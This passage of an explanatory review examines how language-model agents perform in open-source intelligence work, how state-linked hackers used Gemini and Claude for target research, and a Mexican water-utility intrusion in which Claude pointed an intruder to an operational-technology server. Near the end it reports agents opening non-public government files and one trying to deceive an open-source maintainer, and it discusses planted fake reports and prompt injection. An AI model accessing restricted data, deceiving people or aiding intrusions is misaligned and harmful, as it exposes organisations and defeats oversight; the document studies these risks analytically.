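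Common automatic measures can miss this problem because they compare a summary's wording with a reference text. In one comparison, a summary that an expert called sparse scored 0.342 on ROUGE-L, one of these measures, while the summary the expert preferred scored 0.306.

Microsoft's analysts also use an agent that collects more pages, checks technical traces against VirusTotal, a database of malicious files and addresses, and sends a draft to experts for correction. The agent raised accuracy in identifying the attacker from 1.5 to 2.7 with GPT-4o, and from 3.7 to 3.9 with o3-mini. The paper's text reports a 26-percentage-point improvement in the precision of technical traces, but the gains in its detailed results are only about 2 to 5 points. The 26 may be a misplaced decimal point, since the gain for GPT-4o was 2.6.

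One expert was impressed that the agent found a detail about hijacked routers that the expert had missed after reading several articles. Another report was criticized for including too much. The agent's developers chose which comments to publish, so these examples don't show how often the agent helps.

### Why multiple-choice scores are so much higher

GPT-4o looks far more capable on an older test, *CyberMetric* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2024), where it correctly answered 91.25 per cent of a 2,000-question version. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write the full set of 10,000 multiple-choice questions from security standards, books and research papers, and experts spent more than 200 hours checking them.

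Palmieri and colleagues compare this with a mean of 72.24 per cent for human experts, who answered a different set of 80 questions. GPT-4o scored 96.25 per cent on those 80. The human mean appears to be a mistake, because the 19 individual scores behind it average 75.3 per cent. On a fair comparison, GPT-4o still has a large lead, about 96 per cent to 75.

That lead is compatible with GPT-4o's poor results on the analysts' work. A multiple-choice question lists the right answer among four options, so a guess has a 25 per cent chance of being right. An analyst reading about an attack has to decide how many methods the article describes and then name each one. Analysts can also look things up, which Tihanyi and colleagues didn't allow, so their test favours whoever has memorized the most. Analysts also have to judge whether an article deserves their time, which depends partly on what their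 customers need and can't be found in a textbook.

How the researchers checked the questions may also have helped GPT-4o a little. In the large set, experts reviewed only the answers that GPT-4o and two other models had flagged as doubtful, so a wrong answer that all three models agreed with would have been missed. The experts checked every question in the 80- and 500-question versions, though.

One weakness of the analysts' test is that no second group of analysts took it. Two experts might often disagree about which methods an article describes, and if so, a precision of 28 per cent would be less poor than it looks.

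The 500-question version of *CyberMetric* is still in use, for example in *RedSage* (2026), which presents a language model for cybersecurity. GPT-4o scored 93.4 per cent on that version in 2024, which leaves little room to distinguish stronger models.

### One measured hallucination rate

In their July 2026 survey of 74 studies, Palmieri and colleagues use the contrast between the two tests to argue that benchmark scores are no evidence of readiness for open-ended analysis. They also find that researchers have neglected verification, which is a main subject of six studies, compared with 14 for collection and 12 for analysis. Only two of the six offer a technical method for verification.

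More than twenty of the studies name hallucination as a concern, but only one measures how often it occurs in the finished output of an open-source intelligence system. *The impact of artificial intelligence on OSINT technologies* (Allam, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the Italian university LUISS, reports a rate of 4 per cent. The system ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and drew on a private, curated collection of documents, which is much easier than searching the open web. It also failed to complete 11 per cent of its tasks. Even at 4 per cent, a report with 50 claims would contain two unsupported ones on average.

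The survey found that only one study measured hallucination, but it considered only the studies it had collected and defined hallucination narrowly. The profiling experiments at Zhejiang University, for example, counted the false statements in an agent's output but didn't separate those the agent made up from those based on misread or outdated pages.

Another team might also have chosen different studies. Palmieri and colleagues acknowledge that they selected the studies by expert judgement, that nobody could reproduce the selection exactly, and that one person did the screening. Of the 74 studies, 14 apply language models to unrelated subjects such as surgery and quantum computing, and only 48 received the full analysis. One of the survey's four case studies covers the lead author's own system.

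According to the survey, the field has no generally adopted open benchmark. Threat intelligence has benchmarks, including CTIBench, AthenaBench and CyberSOCEval (all cited in *Minerva*, 2026), and the Microsoft test is also public. But teams that build agents for open-source intelligence mostly use their own measures and private data, so nobody can tell which agent is better.

The survey also rates the models' sorting more favorably than the Microsoft results justify. It calls their performance adequate and cites a study in which GPT-4 recognized cybersecurity posts on Twitter with an F1 of 0.94. Recognizing that a post is about security is easier than deciding whether it is worth an analyst's time. In the same study, chatbots did about 25 per cent worse than specialized models at picking out names and technical details.

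### Planted reports and false pages

An agent with a low hallucination rate can still report false claims, because accurately repeating a false web page doesn't count as hallucination. Checking the citation won't reveal the error, since the cited page contains the claim.

Suppose a hacking group publishes an article that blames its latest attack on a rival, and two other sites copy it. An agent investigating the attack finds three pages that agree, so it names the rival and adds the rival's supposed role to its knowledge graph, where it can mislead later searches. Helicase, the supply-chain system, would assign the claim higher confidence with each copy. The Microsoft search test would also give credit for the planted page, because it counts invented details as new information. A page can also contain hidden instructions to the agent, called prompt injection, but a false claim can mislead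 the agent without them.

Palmieri and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ranade and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small and now very old model, to write fake threat reports. Ten professional threat hunters accepted most of the fakes as true, at a rate similar to that for genuine reports. Standard extraction software also added the false claims to a knowledge graph, and queries about attackers then returned wrong answers. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but current models can write much more convincing text than GPT-2 could.

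The survey also cites a study by Niu and colleagues of 1.96 million tweets from 48 communities that share open-source intelligence. They classed about 9 per cent of the content as misinformation. If an agent relied on ten such posts and the false ones were spread evenly, the chance that at least one was false would be

1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 0.61

The study focused on the war in Ukraine, which probably attracted more false claims than ordinary company news does.

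These studies measured whether people believed planted reports and how common false posts were. Neither measured how often a false page changes an agent's conclusion. In the work the survey covers, developers tested agents only on material they assumed was genuine. Researchers could measure the effect of false pages on a frozen copy of the web, like the one FutureSearch uses, by running the same tasks with and without planted pages and counting how many answers changed.

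Checking against an outside database helps only if the database has the relevant record. In one of the Microsoft agent's published reports, VirusTotal confirmed one of four file fingerprints and had no entry for the other three. New attacks often involve new files, so a missing entry doesn't show that a fingerprint is fake.

### The cost of checking everything

Palmieri and colleagues recommend that models collect material and do a first analysis, while analysts remain responsible for verification, reporting and advice to decision-makers. They argue that an early mistake can spread through the rest of an investigation, that a model can't be relied on to detect what it has missed, and that somebody has to be accountable for the result. OpenCanada, an online magazine about foreign policy, also argues that language models aren't good enough to handle a full investigation unless a person sifts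 the results.

In the experiment with fake reports, professionals accepted most of the fakes, which counts against this argument. The survey acknowledges the problem and adds that none of the agent studies it covers tested whether human oversight works. Analysts would probably catch more fakes by tracing a claim to its origin or comparing it with the victim's own records than by judging whether a draft sounds right, but those checks take longer.

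GPT-4o sorted all 488 articles in about 12 minutes. If an analyst needs two minutes per article, sorting them by hand would take more than 16 hours. Checking only the 273 articles that GPT-4o accepted would take about nine hours, but the analyst would miss one article that GPT-4o wrongly rejected. Checking the rejected articles as well would save no time over sorting by hand.

The volume of material strengthens the case for automation, and OpenCanada argues that analysts need new tools to cope with it. But automation may save less time in practice than vendors suggest. The Association of British Investigators contrasts marketing promises of dramatic efficiency gains with the experience of most practitioners, who are trying AI on limited tasks such as summarizing documents and organizing notes.

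How much an analyst checks should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. A wrongly rejected article may do little harm if other outlets cover the same attack, so an analyst could check a random sample of the rejections. Blaming the wrong group or government is much harder to undo, and the models did worse at describing who was behind an attack than at explaining how it happened. An analyst should therefore trace the evidence for who was responsible to its source every time, even if that takes hours.

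## State-linked hackers who used commercial models to study companies

Hacking groups research their targets before they attack, and some now use commercial AI models to do it. The companies that run those models can see what the groups ask. Google's Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described one case in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 12 February. Hackers backed by the North Korean government, whom Google calls UNC2970, had used Google's Gemini model to research major defence and cybersecurity companies. They looked up specific technical jobs at those companies and what the jobs paid.

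Employers publish much of this information in job advertisements, and it could help hackers pose as recruiters. The Hacker News (2026) reports that UNC2970 overlaps with Lazarus Group, another name for North Korean hackers, and is best known for Operation Dream Job, a long-running campaign that used false job offers to get malware onto the computers of people in aerospace, defence and energy. Google adds that the group has consistently posed as corporate recruiters.

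### What a false recruiter gains from a salary figure

Suppose somebody poses as a recruiter and writes to the engineer who maintains Marrowby's ovens. The engineer will probably ignore a vague offer of an exciting role in food production, and may distrust a salary three times the usual one. An offer with the right job title and a salary 15 per cent above the going rate looks like one from a real recruiter. A list of technical jobs also helps the group guess which employees can reach the systems that interest it.

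The research doesn't have to be very good. Real salaries vary, so an estimate that is 10 per cent off is still usable, and a job title from last year's advertisement will often still be right. In the phishing study by Heiding and colleagues, 88 per cent of the profiles were good enough. At that rate, a group that writes to a hundred people wastes only about a dozen emails.

Google doesn't say whether UNC2970 based any job offer on Gemini's answers. The published facts support a rating of level 2 on the four-level scale, and the group had an obvious use for the research. Level 4 would require evidence that the answers shaped an actual offer.

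### Research that came before phishing emails

Google could also compare two other groups' research with what they did next. UNC6418, whose sponsor Google hasn't identified, used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, Google saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. This case comes closer to level 4, though Google doesn't say whether Gemini supplied the addresses or the hackers already had them.

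Temp.HEX, a group based in China, used Gemini and other AI tools to compile details about specific people, including some in Pakistan. It also collected information on how separatist organizations in various countries are structured and run. Google saw no attack that followed directly from this research, but the group soon added similar targets in Pakistan to its campaign. The timing suggests a link, but the group's interest in Pakistan would probably explain both the research and the targeting.

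APT42, a group backed by the Iranian government, searched for organizations' official email addresses and researched possible business partners to find a believable reason to make contact. This requires knowing how two organizations are connected, so it is a modest example of level 3 work.

In The Record's *Nation-state hackers ramping up use of Gemini for target reconnaissance, malware coding*, John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, is cautious about comparing countries. He says North Korea and Iran were early to use AI to deceive people, while Chinese groups are developing various uses for agents.

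### Who decides what to look up next

Google's description of UNC2970 suggests that the hackers typed questions into a chatbot. Gemini may have run several searches to answer each question, which would make it an agent in the sense used here, but the hackers apparently decided what to ask next. Google said in the same report that hackers were only beginning to show interest in building their own agents.

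Later cases involve more automation. The table includes some from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on hackers and others who misused its Claude models.

| Reported by | What the model or agents worked on | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Google, February 2026 (UNC2970) | Jobs and pay at defence and cybersecurity companies | Apparently asked each question |
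| Google, May 2026 (unnamed hackers) | Departments and outside partners of large companies | Wrote the prompts |
| Google, May 2026 (suspected Chinese group) | Computer systems of two Asian technology companies | Deployed agents that chose their own next steps |
| Anthropic, September 2026 (GTG-20006) | Public material for lists of phishing targets | Mainly refined the agents' instructions |
| Anthropic, September 2026 (GTG-10007) | Military documents, contract notices, social media | Set up agents that ran on a schedule |
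| Google, November 2026 (unnamed operator) | Flaws in popular web software | Set up a system that wrote and launched attacks unaided |

The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers who asked models for the hierarchies of particular departments, especially finance, internal security and human resources. They also asked about large companies' relationships with outside firms, which is level 3 research. Google believes such answers help hackers write convincing emails to staff with access to sensitive data. Another hacker tried to find out the exact make and model of one person's computer, and asked the AI for photographs of the person using it. All these hackers were prompting a model. Google observes that hackers mostly use models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting.

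The suspected Chinese group gave its agents much more freedom. The agents recorded their findings in a knowledge graph and used it to choose their next tool. But they were examining computer systems, not finding out who worked at the companies or whom the companies depended on. Security firms call both "reconnaissance", so a report of autonomous reconnaissance may not involve any research into the organization itself.

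The September 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* is subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy", and Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals* quotes Google's claim that hackers had moved beyond simple prompts over the previous quarter. But Google had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous pipeline on real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). One Chinese group had tried to design an automated attack system with Gemini, but Google saw only attempts to build it.

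In the September findings, Basin Castle, a Chinese espionage group, used language models for tasks ranging from researching targets to fixing problems during a break-in, according to Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026). *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Russian group went a little further towards automatic collection by experimenting with models in bots that monitor channels on the messaging service Telegram for information of interest to the Russian authorities.

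Two months later, Google reported that hackers had for the first time automated both the search for flaws and the attacks without a human in the loop. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes the system, which studied newly released security updates to learn how to attack websites that hadn't installed them. The operator left notes in Russian and seems to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. The article mentions no government sponsor.

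This system was autonomous, but it needed almost no knowledge of the organizations it could target. It could attack a website that ran the faulty software, no matter who owned the site or worked there. A false job offer requires far more knowledge of the organization, but the evidence that AI carries out such attacks autonomously is weaker. In the same November findings, Google described a suspected North Korean group, Midnight Neptune, that set up false recruiter profiles to attack cryptocurrency organizations. Watermarks confirmed that AI had generated the recruiters' photographs, but it's impossible to tell from them whether AI also helped choose whom to approach or what to offer.

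### Agents that collected public documents unattended

Anthropic gives better evidence of agents doing the research themselves. In November 2025, it described a suspected state-sponsored campaign of autonomous attacks, GTG-1002. By September 2026, it said, every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, had adopted this method. In most of the operations it described, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

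GTG-20006, which Anthropic associates with Russian espionage, researched or attacked more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group used AI to gather information from public sources and build lists of phishing targets. It also automated sending the emails and monitoring for successful break-ins, and people stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. If Anthropic's account is right, this is level 4, because the group used the research to help choose who received the emails. Anthropic doesn't say how accurate the lists were or how many of the targets the group already knew about.

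The group got its most detailed supply-chain information by stealing the development software for a drone's vision system and reverse-engineering it over several days. It obtained the list of components, the suppliers the product depended on and details of an unannounced product. Public research would probably have missed much of this because it was confidential, like the deals that Fukada and Mizuno's network can't include.

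GTG-10007 automated more of the research from public sources. Anthropic describes the group's members as Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, who targeted roughly fifty organizations. Thirteen agents ran on a schedule and downloaded material from selected websites, including US military and government pages such as contract notices. Other software then summarized and scored the material in the style of an intelligence report and sent digests to a portal. Anthropic doesn't mention any step that verified the results.

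It is also unclear whether anyone acted on the digests. Anthropic says the group's hands-on intrusions were all against victims in China, but it also reports that the group took citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia, possibly through an automated workflow. The group's link to a government is uncertain too. Anthropic says the collected material matched state intelligence priorities, which is weaker evidence than an order or a payment.

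The hackers in Anthropic's report used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models, so these cases are a poor guide to how much the strongest systems could help a hacker.

### What the companies' logs leave out

Google and Anthropic don't report how often the models' answers about organizations were correct in any of these cases. The errors Google mentions are in code. In May, it found an invented severity score in a criminal group's attack program, one of several signs that a model had helped to write it. Help Net Security reported that hundreds of supposed attack programs for two newly fixed flaws appeared online in October 2026 and didn't work. Hackers soon find out when a program they run is faulty, but they may never learn that an offer went unanswered because it had the wrong job title.

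The reports also lack a good comparison with what the hackers could have done without AI. Anthropic looks at speed, scale and depth to try to judge "uplift", the additional harm an attacker did because of AI. But it can observe only the operation that used AI, so it has to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

Using a model probably helped UNC2970 mainly by saving time. A person with an ordinary search engine could find many of the same jobs and salaries, and Google emphasizes that models save hackers the manual labour of profiling. Manual research took 23 minutes per person in the phishing study, so researching 100 people would take about 38 hours, or a week's work.

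That saving could still matter. If 2 per cent of recipients fall for a false job offer, sending 1,000 offers instead of 100 deceives twenty people instead of two, even if the offers are no more convincing. Google's own position is close to that of a sceptic who says the hackers could have done all this by hand. In February, Google wrote that it had not seen state-backed groups gain breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally changed the threat. In November, Hultquist said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers were mostly still exploiting known, unfixed problems, but much faster and on a larger scale.

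Both companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and aren't typical. The published cases are therefore evidence that hackers do this kind of research, but not of how common it is. The selection can leave out careful groups. Gizmodo describes a group aligned with China's interests that ran an open model inside its victims' cloud systems, which left less of a trail than a commercial service would.

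Google also has a commercial interest here. *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), a post on Google's blog, promotes a defence product built on Gemini alongside its warning. That is a reason to want outside confirmation of the findings, though it doesn't make them false. Most of the press coverage can't provide that confirmation because it relies on Google's reports and interviews with Google employees.

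The FBI warned in November 2026 that, since at least August, hackers had been using one of the agent frameworks Google describes. Microsoft also described a method that GTG-20006 used to attack people through hotel Wi-Fi. This outside evidence makes it more likely that the attacks happened as described, but it doesn't show how much of the research the models did. To find that out, a provider could let outside researchers check a random sample of the answers hackers received and then look for the same facts without the model.

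### Why spies and recruiters look alike

A recruiter or a market researcher might ask Gemini the same questions as UNC2970, and Google usually can't tell what the person asking plans to do with the answers. Google acknowledges that the group's activity blurs the line between "routine professional research and malicious reconnaissance".

Hackers can also lie about their purpose. Google says a Chinese group, APT31, pretended to be testing security software when it asked Gemini to help find weaknesses in specific American targets. Real security testers ask similar questions about their clients.

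Even a very accurate detector would struggle, because hackers are so rare among the people who ask. Suppose a million people a month ask a model about jobs and pay at defence companies, and 100 of them are hackers. A detector that catches 99 per cent of the hackers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 99 hackers and 9,999 innocent people. The share of flagged users who are hackers would be

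99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 1%

For half of the flagged users to be hackers, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,000.

Some requests are easier to judge, such as those for someone else's account credentials or photographs of a particular person at their computer, which market researchers rarely need. Providers can also use evidence other than the questions themselves. In the February cases that involved hacking tools, Google says it acted on the groups' "operational security failures", meaning mistakes that exposed them. With UNC6418, Google could connect the research to a later phishing campaign, but by then the hackers already had the information they needed.

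A provider that knows who owns an account may still not know who is using it. Anthropic found that hackers had stolen its customers' API keys, the codes that give software access to a model, and were using them, so the activity seemed to come from those customers.

Google disabled the accounts and other assets it had connected with UNC2970. That stops further questions from those accounts, but the group can keep using the answers it already has about jobs and salaries until those change. If a provider instead refused all questions about jobs and salaries at sensitive companies, the hackers could go back to reading job advertisements.

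## A Mexican water utility and the evidence on physical facilities

The hackers in Google's and Anthropic's reports mostly used AI to study people, companies and software. In January 2026, an unidentified intruder used AI inside the network of a water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. Claude picked out a system connected to the utility's operational technology, the computers that run its physical equipment.

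The cybersecurity company Gambit Security uncovered the intrusion while investigating a larger campaign against Mexican government bodies. It asked Dragos, which specializes in protecting industrial control systems, to look into the utility. Dragos examined more than 350 files for its paper *AI in the Breach*, most of them attack programs that Claude had written. Claude also planned the intrusion, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data and wrote reports in Spanish.

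Sources differ on the size of the campaign, which ran from December 2025 to February 2026. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* lists 11 government organizations and the utility. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, which reports on Gambit's publications, lists nine agencies. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* reports at least ten, including a financial institution. The totals may differ because the sources define a government body differently. The discrepancy does not affect the account of what happened at the utility.

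### A system the intruder hadn't asked about

The intruder asked Claude to survey the utility's internal network and said nothing about control systems. According to Dragos, Claude came across a server that passes data between the office computers and the operational technology. It recognized what the server was for and judged it a valuable target. It then researched the manufacturer's documentation and tried to get in, but every attempt failed.

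SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, which summarizes Dragos' full report, adds that the intruder went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control systems or been able to see how the plant was running.

The user didn't explicitly ask Claude to choose a target, but someone who asks for a survey of a network presumably wants to hear about anything valuable on it. Claude's contribution was knowing that this server mattered more at a water utility than the office machines around it.

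### Access, training and public documents

That knowledge could have come from the intruder's access, Claude's training, or documents Claude looked up. Suppose an intruder in Marrowby's office network finds a page that shows the temperature of every oven. The intruder can learn that the page exists only by having access to the network. A model could know from training that such a page probably belongs to the system that runs the ovens. The maker's manual, which may be public, explains how the system works. The intruder never needs to search the web for Marrowby.

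| What Claude had to know | Most likely source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The utility has this server | The intruder's access | Strong, because Claude found it on the internal network |
| Such a server is a link to operational technology and therefore valuable | Training, perhaps with help from text on the server's own page | Fairly good, because the intruder supplied no such context and Dragos describes research only at a later stage |
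| How the product works | Public documentation | Good that Claude consulted it, but none that it helped |

The best-supported claim in the case is that Claude recognized the server's function. Dragos' page promoting the full report says, "The adversary had no meaningful OT knowledge. The AI provided it." The report itself is more careful and says only that the intruder didn't demonstrate such knowledge. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, a notice to water companies, also refers to an actor with "no demonstrated OT expertise". The careful wording is better because an intruder who knew a lot about water plants might never have mentioned it to Claude.

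It's also unclear how much Claude worked out for itself. If the server's page displayed the product's name or described its purpose, Claude needed less background knowledge than if it had only a bare login screen. Researchers could test this by removing the identifying text from the page and showing it to the model with search turned off.

The research in public documents was real but limited. A manufacturer's manual describes a product the same way for every customer, so it contains no institutional knowledge about the utility. The failed attempts also don't show whether Claude got anything wrong, because accurate documentation can be useless at a site with different settings.

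The recognition arguably reaches level 4 on the four-level scale, because the attempt on the server depended on it. But the key fact, that this utility had such a server, came from inside the network, so the case is weak evidence about how well an agent can research a facility from public sources.

The intruder's access also probably revealed much more about the organization than a web search would have. SOCRadar, another security company, lists about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 records of suppliers' bids among the utility's exposed data. Someone with those files would have little need to piece together the utility's supplier network from search results.

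### Companies that sell protection

Dragos, which sells a platform for protecting operational technology, concludes from the case that firewalls and software updates are no longer enough and that utilities also need to monitor their control networks. This is an argument for buying its product. Gambit has an interest too. It announced $61 million in funding at about the time it published its first findings, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*.

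Dragos plays down other aspects of the case. It says that it hasn't seen hackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure, and that current models offer no new techniques against industrial systems. Dragos would probably have left these points out if it only wanted to frighten customers.

There is little independent confirmation. Anthropic said it had investigated the claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. This supports the report that somebody misused Claude, but not the details about the server. WaterISAC cites Dragos' post as its source. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, has an AI-generated summary.

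Dragos says far more hackers know how to break into office networks than know anything about industrial plants. Its main worry is that some hackers without that knowledge may try to reach control systems if a model points them out. This is plausible, but we can't tell from a single case how often it will happen. Dragos also says Claude found the server within hours of the intruder gaining access and that a person would usually take considerably longer, but it gives no measured comparison. We also don't know how often a model in the same position would overlook such a server or mistake an unimportant one for a way into the plant, and a security company is unlikely to publish a report about either mistake.

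### Mines, refineries and power plants in company filings

A water utility's internal network is confidential, but the location, owner and capacity of a large facility are often public. Almost nobody has published a test of how accurately an agent can compile these details. Helicase's lithium graph, for example, included refineries and factories but has no accuracy score of its own.

The closest test is in *An Automated LLM-based Pipeline for Asset-Level Database Creation to Assess Deforestation Impact* (Menon and Serban, 2025), from Imperial College London. The pipeline reads US companies' annual reports and lists each company's physical assets, with their locations, owners and commodities, so that the data can be used to check compliance with European deforestation rules. It used a compressed version of Gemma 2, a small model from 2024. The model followed fixed steps rather than working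 as an agent, and the researchers gave it the filings, so it didn't have to find its sources.

The researchers compared the pipeline's results for fifteen companies with lists of mines, refineries and power plants from the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG). Their coverage score is the share of LSEG's facilities that the pipeline also found, so it measures recall against an incomplete list. Two companies have no score, and the averages below are simple averages across the other thirteen.

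| Sector | Companies scored | Lowest coverage | Highest coverage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | 5 | 55% (Southern Copper) | 92% (Freeport-McMoRan) | 69% |
| Oil and gas | 4 | 0% (Exxon Mobil) | 100% (ConocoPhillips) | 55% |
| Utilities | 4 | 13% (Exelon) | 50% (Consolidated Edison) | 33% |

The scores at both extremes are misleading. Exxon Mobil probably scored zero because of a formatting problem. Oil companies and utilities often list their sites in tables, which the pipeline had read as ordinary prose. Menon and Serban fixed this and reported a large improvement, and their later results include matches for Exxon Mobil.

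ConocoPhillips's score of 100 per cent may reflect a single facility. LSEG's lists confirmed 0.71 per cent of the pipeline's entries for the company, and adding a web check raised this to 6.43 per cent. These figures are consistent with 140 entries, one confirmed by LSEG's lists and nine by the two checks combined. If LSEG listed only one ConocoPhillips facility, the pipeline needed to find only that one for a perfect score.

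The matching was also loose. The software treated two entries as a possible match if their text similarity was at least 0.6 out of 1. Suppose Marrowby's sites are called Marrowby North Bakery and Marrowby South Bakery. The names share 19 of their 21 characters in the same order, so a standard measure gives them a similarity of 19/21, or about 0.90. A pipeline that found only one of the bakeries could get credit for both.

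Precision is even less certain. The two checks together covered a third of the entries for Dominion Energy and a smaller share for every other company. Many of the remaining entries were general descriptions, such as "natural gas fields", with no name to look up. They may well be correct, but they would be little use to someone looking for a particular site.

The only direct figures come from a small test on 30 passages from one mining company's filings, in which Gemma 2 had a precision of 0.63 and a recall of 0.62. The researchers later improved the instructions, so the final pipeline may have done better. At least one of the test's published figures for another model, Mistral-7B, is wrong. They are a precision of 0.54, a recall of 0.58 and an F1 of 0.60, but F1 can't be higher than the ordinary average of precision and recall, which here is 0.56.

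For the web check, one model answered questions about each named facility from search results, and a second model judged whether the answer agreed with the database. Average agreement per company ranged from 0.31 to 0.57. These scores understate accuracy because the judging was strict. When the database correctly placed a power station in the United States but the search result didn't include a country, the entry scored zero. Scores also fell when the database listed a mine's by-products and the web page listed only one metal.

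Newer models can probably read the documents much better. In *Structured dataset of reported cloud seeding activities in the United States* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini extracted about 95 per cent of fields correctly in a check of 200 records. But the researchers supplied the reports, which were all official and covered a single activity. An agent researching a mine or a factory first has to find the documents and decide whether they describe the same site.

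### Estimates of data centres

Data centres have attracted more of this research because of their demand for electricity. In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify AI data centres from company, government and media documents. They projected the load on regional power grids and estimated that data centres could use nearly half of Ireland's generating capacity by 2030. A mistake in the list of sites would carry over into these projections.

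The best available figures come from a project where people do most of the work. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers combine satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate the size of data centres. They use AI tools to search for documents, often to find a more precise address, and sometimes search through and inspect permits by hand.

On 6 November 2026, Epoch estimated that its database covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 78 per cent. A year earlier, the figure was 15 per cent, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. These are shares of capacity, not of sites, and Epoch says the database misses many smaller data centres. No one can tell how much of the increase is due to AI tools.

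Epoch AI also estimates that 80 per cent of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 megawatts, the true figure should be between about 71 and 140 megawatts in four cases out of five. Where it could compare its cooling model's predictions with another value, they were between 77 and 118 per cent of that value. But the researchers had adjusted the model using the same data, so it could be less accurate on new sites.

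Documents alone would often not be enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* argues that permits and company publications need an independent check, which satellite images can provide. Its author contributed to Epoch's project, so this isn't an outside opinion, but it is a reasonable one. A permit shows what a company planned to build, and an agent that reads only text can't check whether the building is there.

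### Why facilities are harder to assess than companies

To score an agent, researchers need to know which records describe the same facility. A company usually has a legal name and a registration number, but a facility may have neither. Marrowby's second bakery, for instance, might have a flour store across the road. Two databases could correctly list the bakery and the store differently, one as a single site and the other as two.

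Records of mines are especially hard to match. Pyo and Chiang (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generating Labeled Mineral Site Record Linkage Data*, tried to match records of the same mine in different databases. One record may give the position of the entrance and another the centre of the deposit, and some old positions are wrong by up to 50 kilometres. Matching records in the mining databases could be 35 kilometres apart, compared with at most 2.5 kilometres in restaurant and shop listings. Records close together sometimes described different mines. Experts can need several days to match a couple of hundred records by hand, so a large answer key takes a lot of their time to build.

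Capacity is hard to score because it has several meanings. A data centre's total power includes cooling and lighting as well as the computers. By default, Epoch AI assumes that peak total power is 1.2 times the computers' power at sites run by the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times elsewhere. A site whose computers use 100 megawatts could have a total of 140. An agent that reports 140 would be marked wrong if the answer key lists 100, even though both figures are correct. At one large site in Texas, Epoch had six estimates of each building's total power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

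Ownership can be just as ambiguous. One company may own a data centre while another rents the computers in it, often under a secret agreement. For mines and refineries, Menon and Serban found that their pipeline listed the partners in joint ventures while LSEG recorded only the main owner. Both answers are defensible, but they count as a disagreement in the comparison.

The answer key also goes out of date. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* shows that researchers cut their estimate for one Huawei data centre from 184 to 170 megawatts on 6 November 2026. An agent's estimate that matched the database the day before would then have been 8 per cent too high, even if nothing at the site had changed.

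Even a commercial database can be too incomplete to check an agent's findings. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) found no reliable open list of American data centres, so it used one from a data company, Baxtel. The list covered 675 very large sites but gave the power capacity of only 397, or 59 per cent, so it couldn't be used to check an agent's capacity figures for the other 278. Outside the United States, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) reviewed 775 data centres and found that many records lacked precise financial or technical details and that sources used different terms for the same things.

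Researchers have had to invent data about what happens inside a facility. *PowerBench* (2026) tests agents on synthetic records of a power system because real ones are confidential. The records cover 761 devices and include 24,939 documents and two years of hourly measurements. The best model reached a joint accuracy of 74.2 per cent. This result gives some indication of how an agent might help an engineer who already has access to the records, or an intruder like the one in Monterrey, but it doesn't measure what an agent could learn from outside.

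Power plants in a country with a complete official register would be a better place to start. Researchers could hide the register from agents, have them compile the plants' locations, owners and capacities from other public documents, and score each field separately. They would need to set the permitted error in advance and specify which kind of capacity they meant. An agent that did well on American power plants might still find very little about a mine in a country with fewer public sources. *Synthetic Reflections on Resource Extraction* (2026), which gathered background information on mines around the world, found that countries that restrict public opinion also tend to have fewer sources on mining.

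## Agents that reached real organizations during tests and training

An agent that searches the live web during a test can affect the organizations it researches. In 2026, OpenAI's agents collected data from dozens of institutions and opened non-public files on an Australian government portal, and an agent running on an Anthropic model tried to deceive the maintainer of an open-source project. These cases differ from those in which hackers used commercial models to study their targets, because nobody had asked for an attack on a real organization.

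### Statistics from 55 websites

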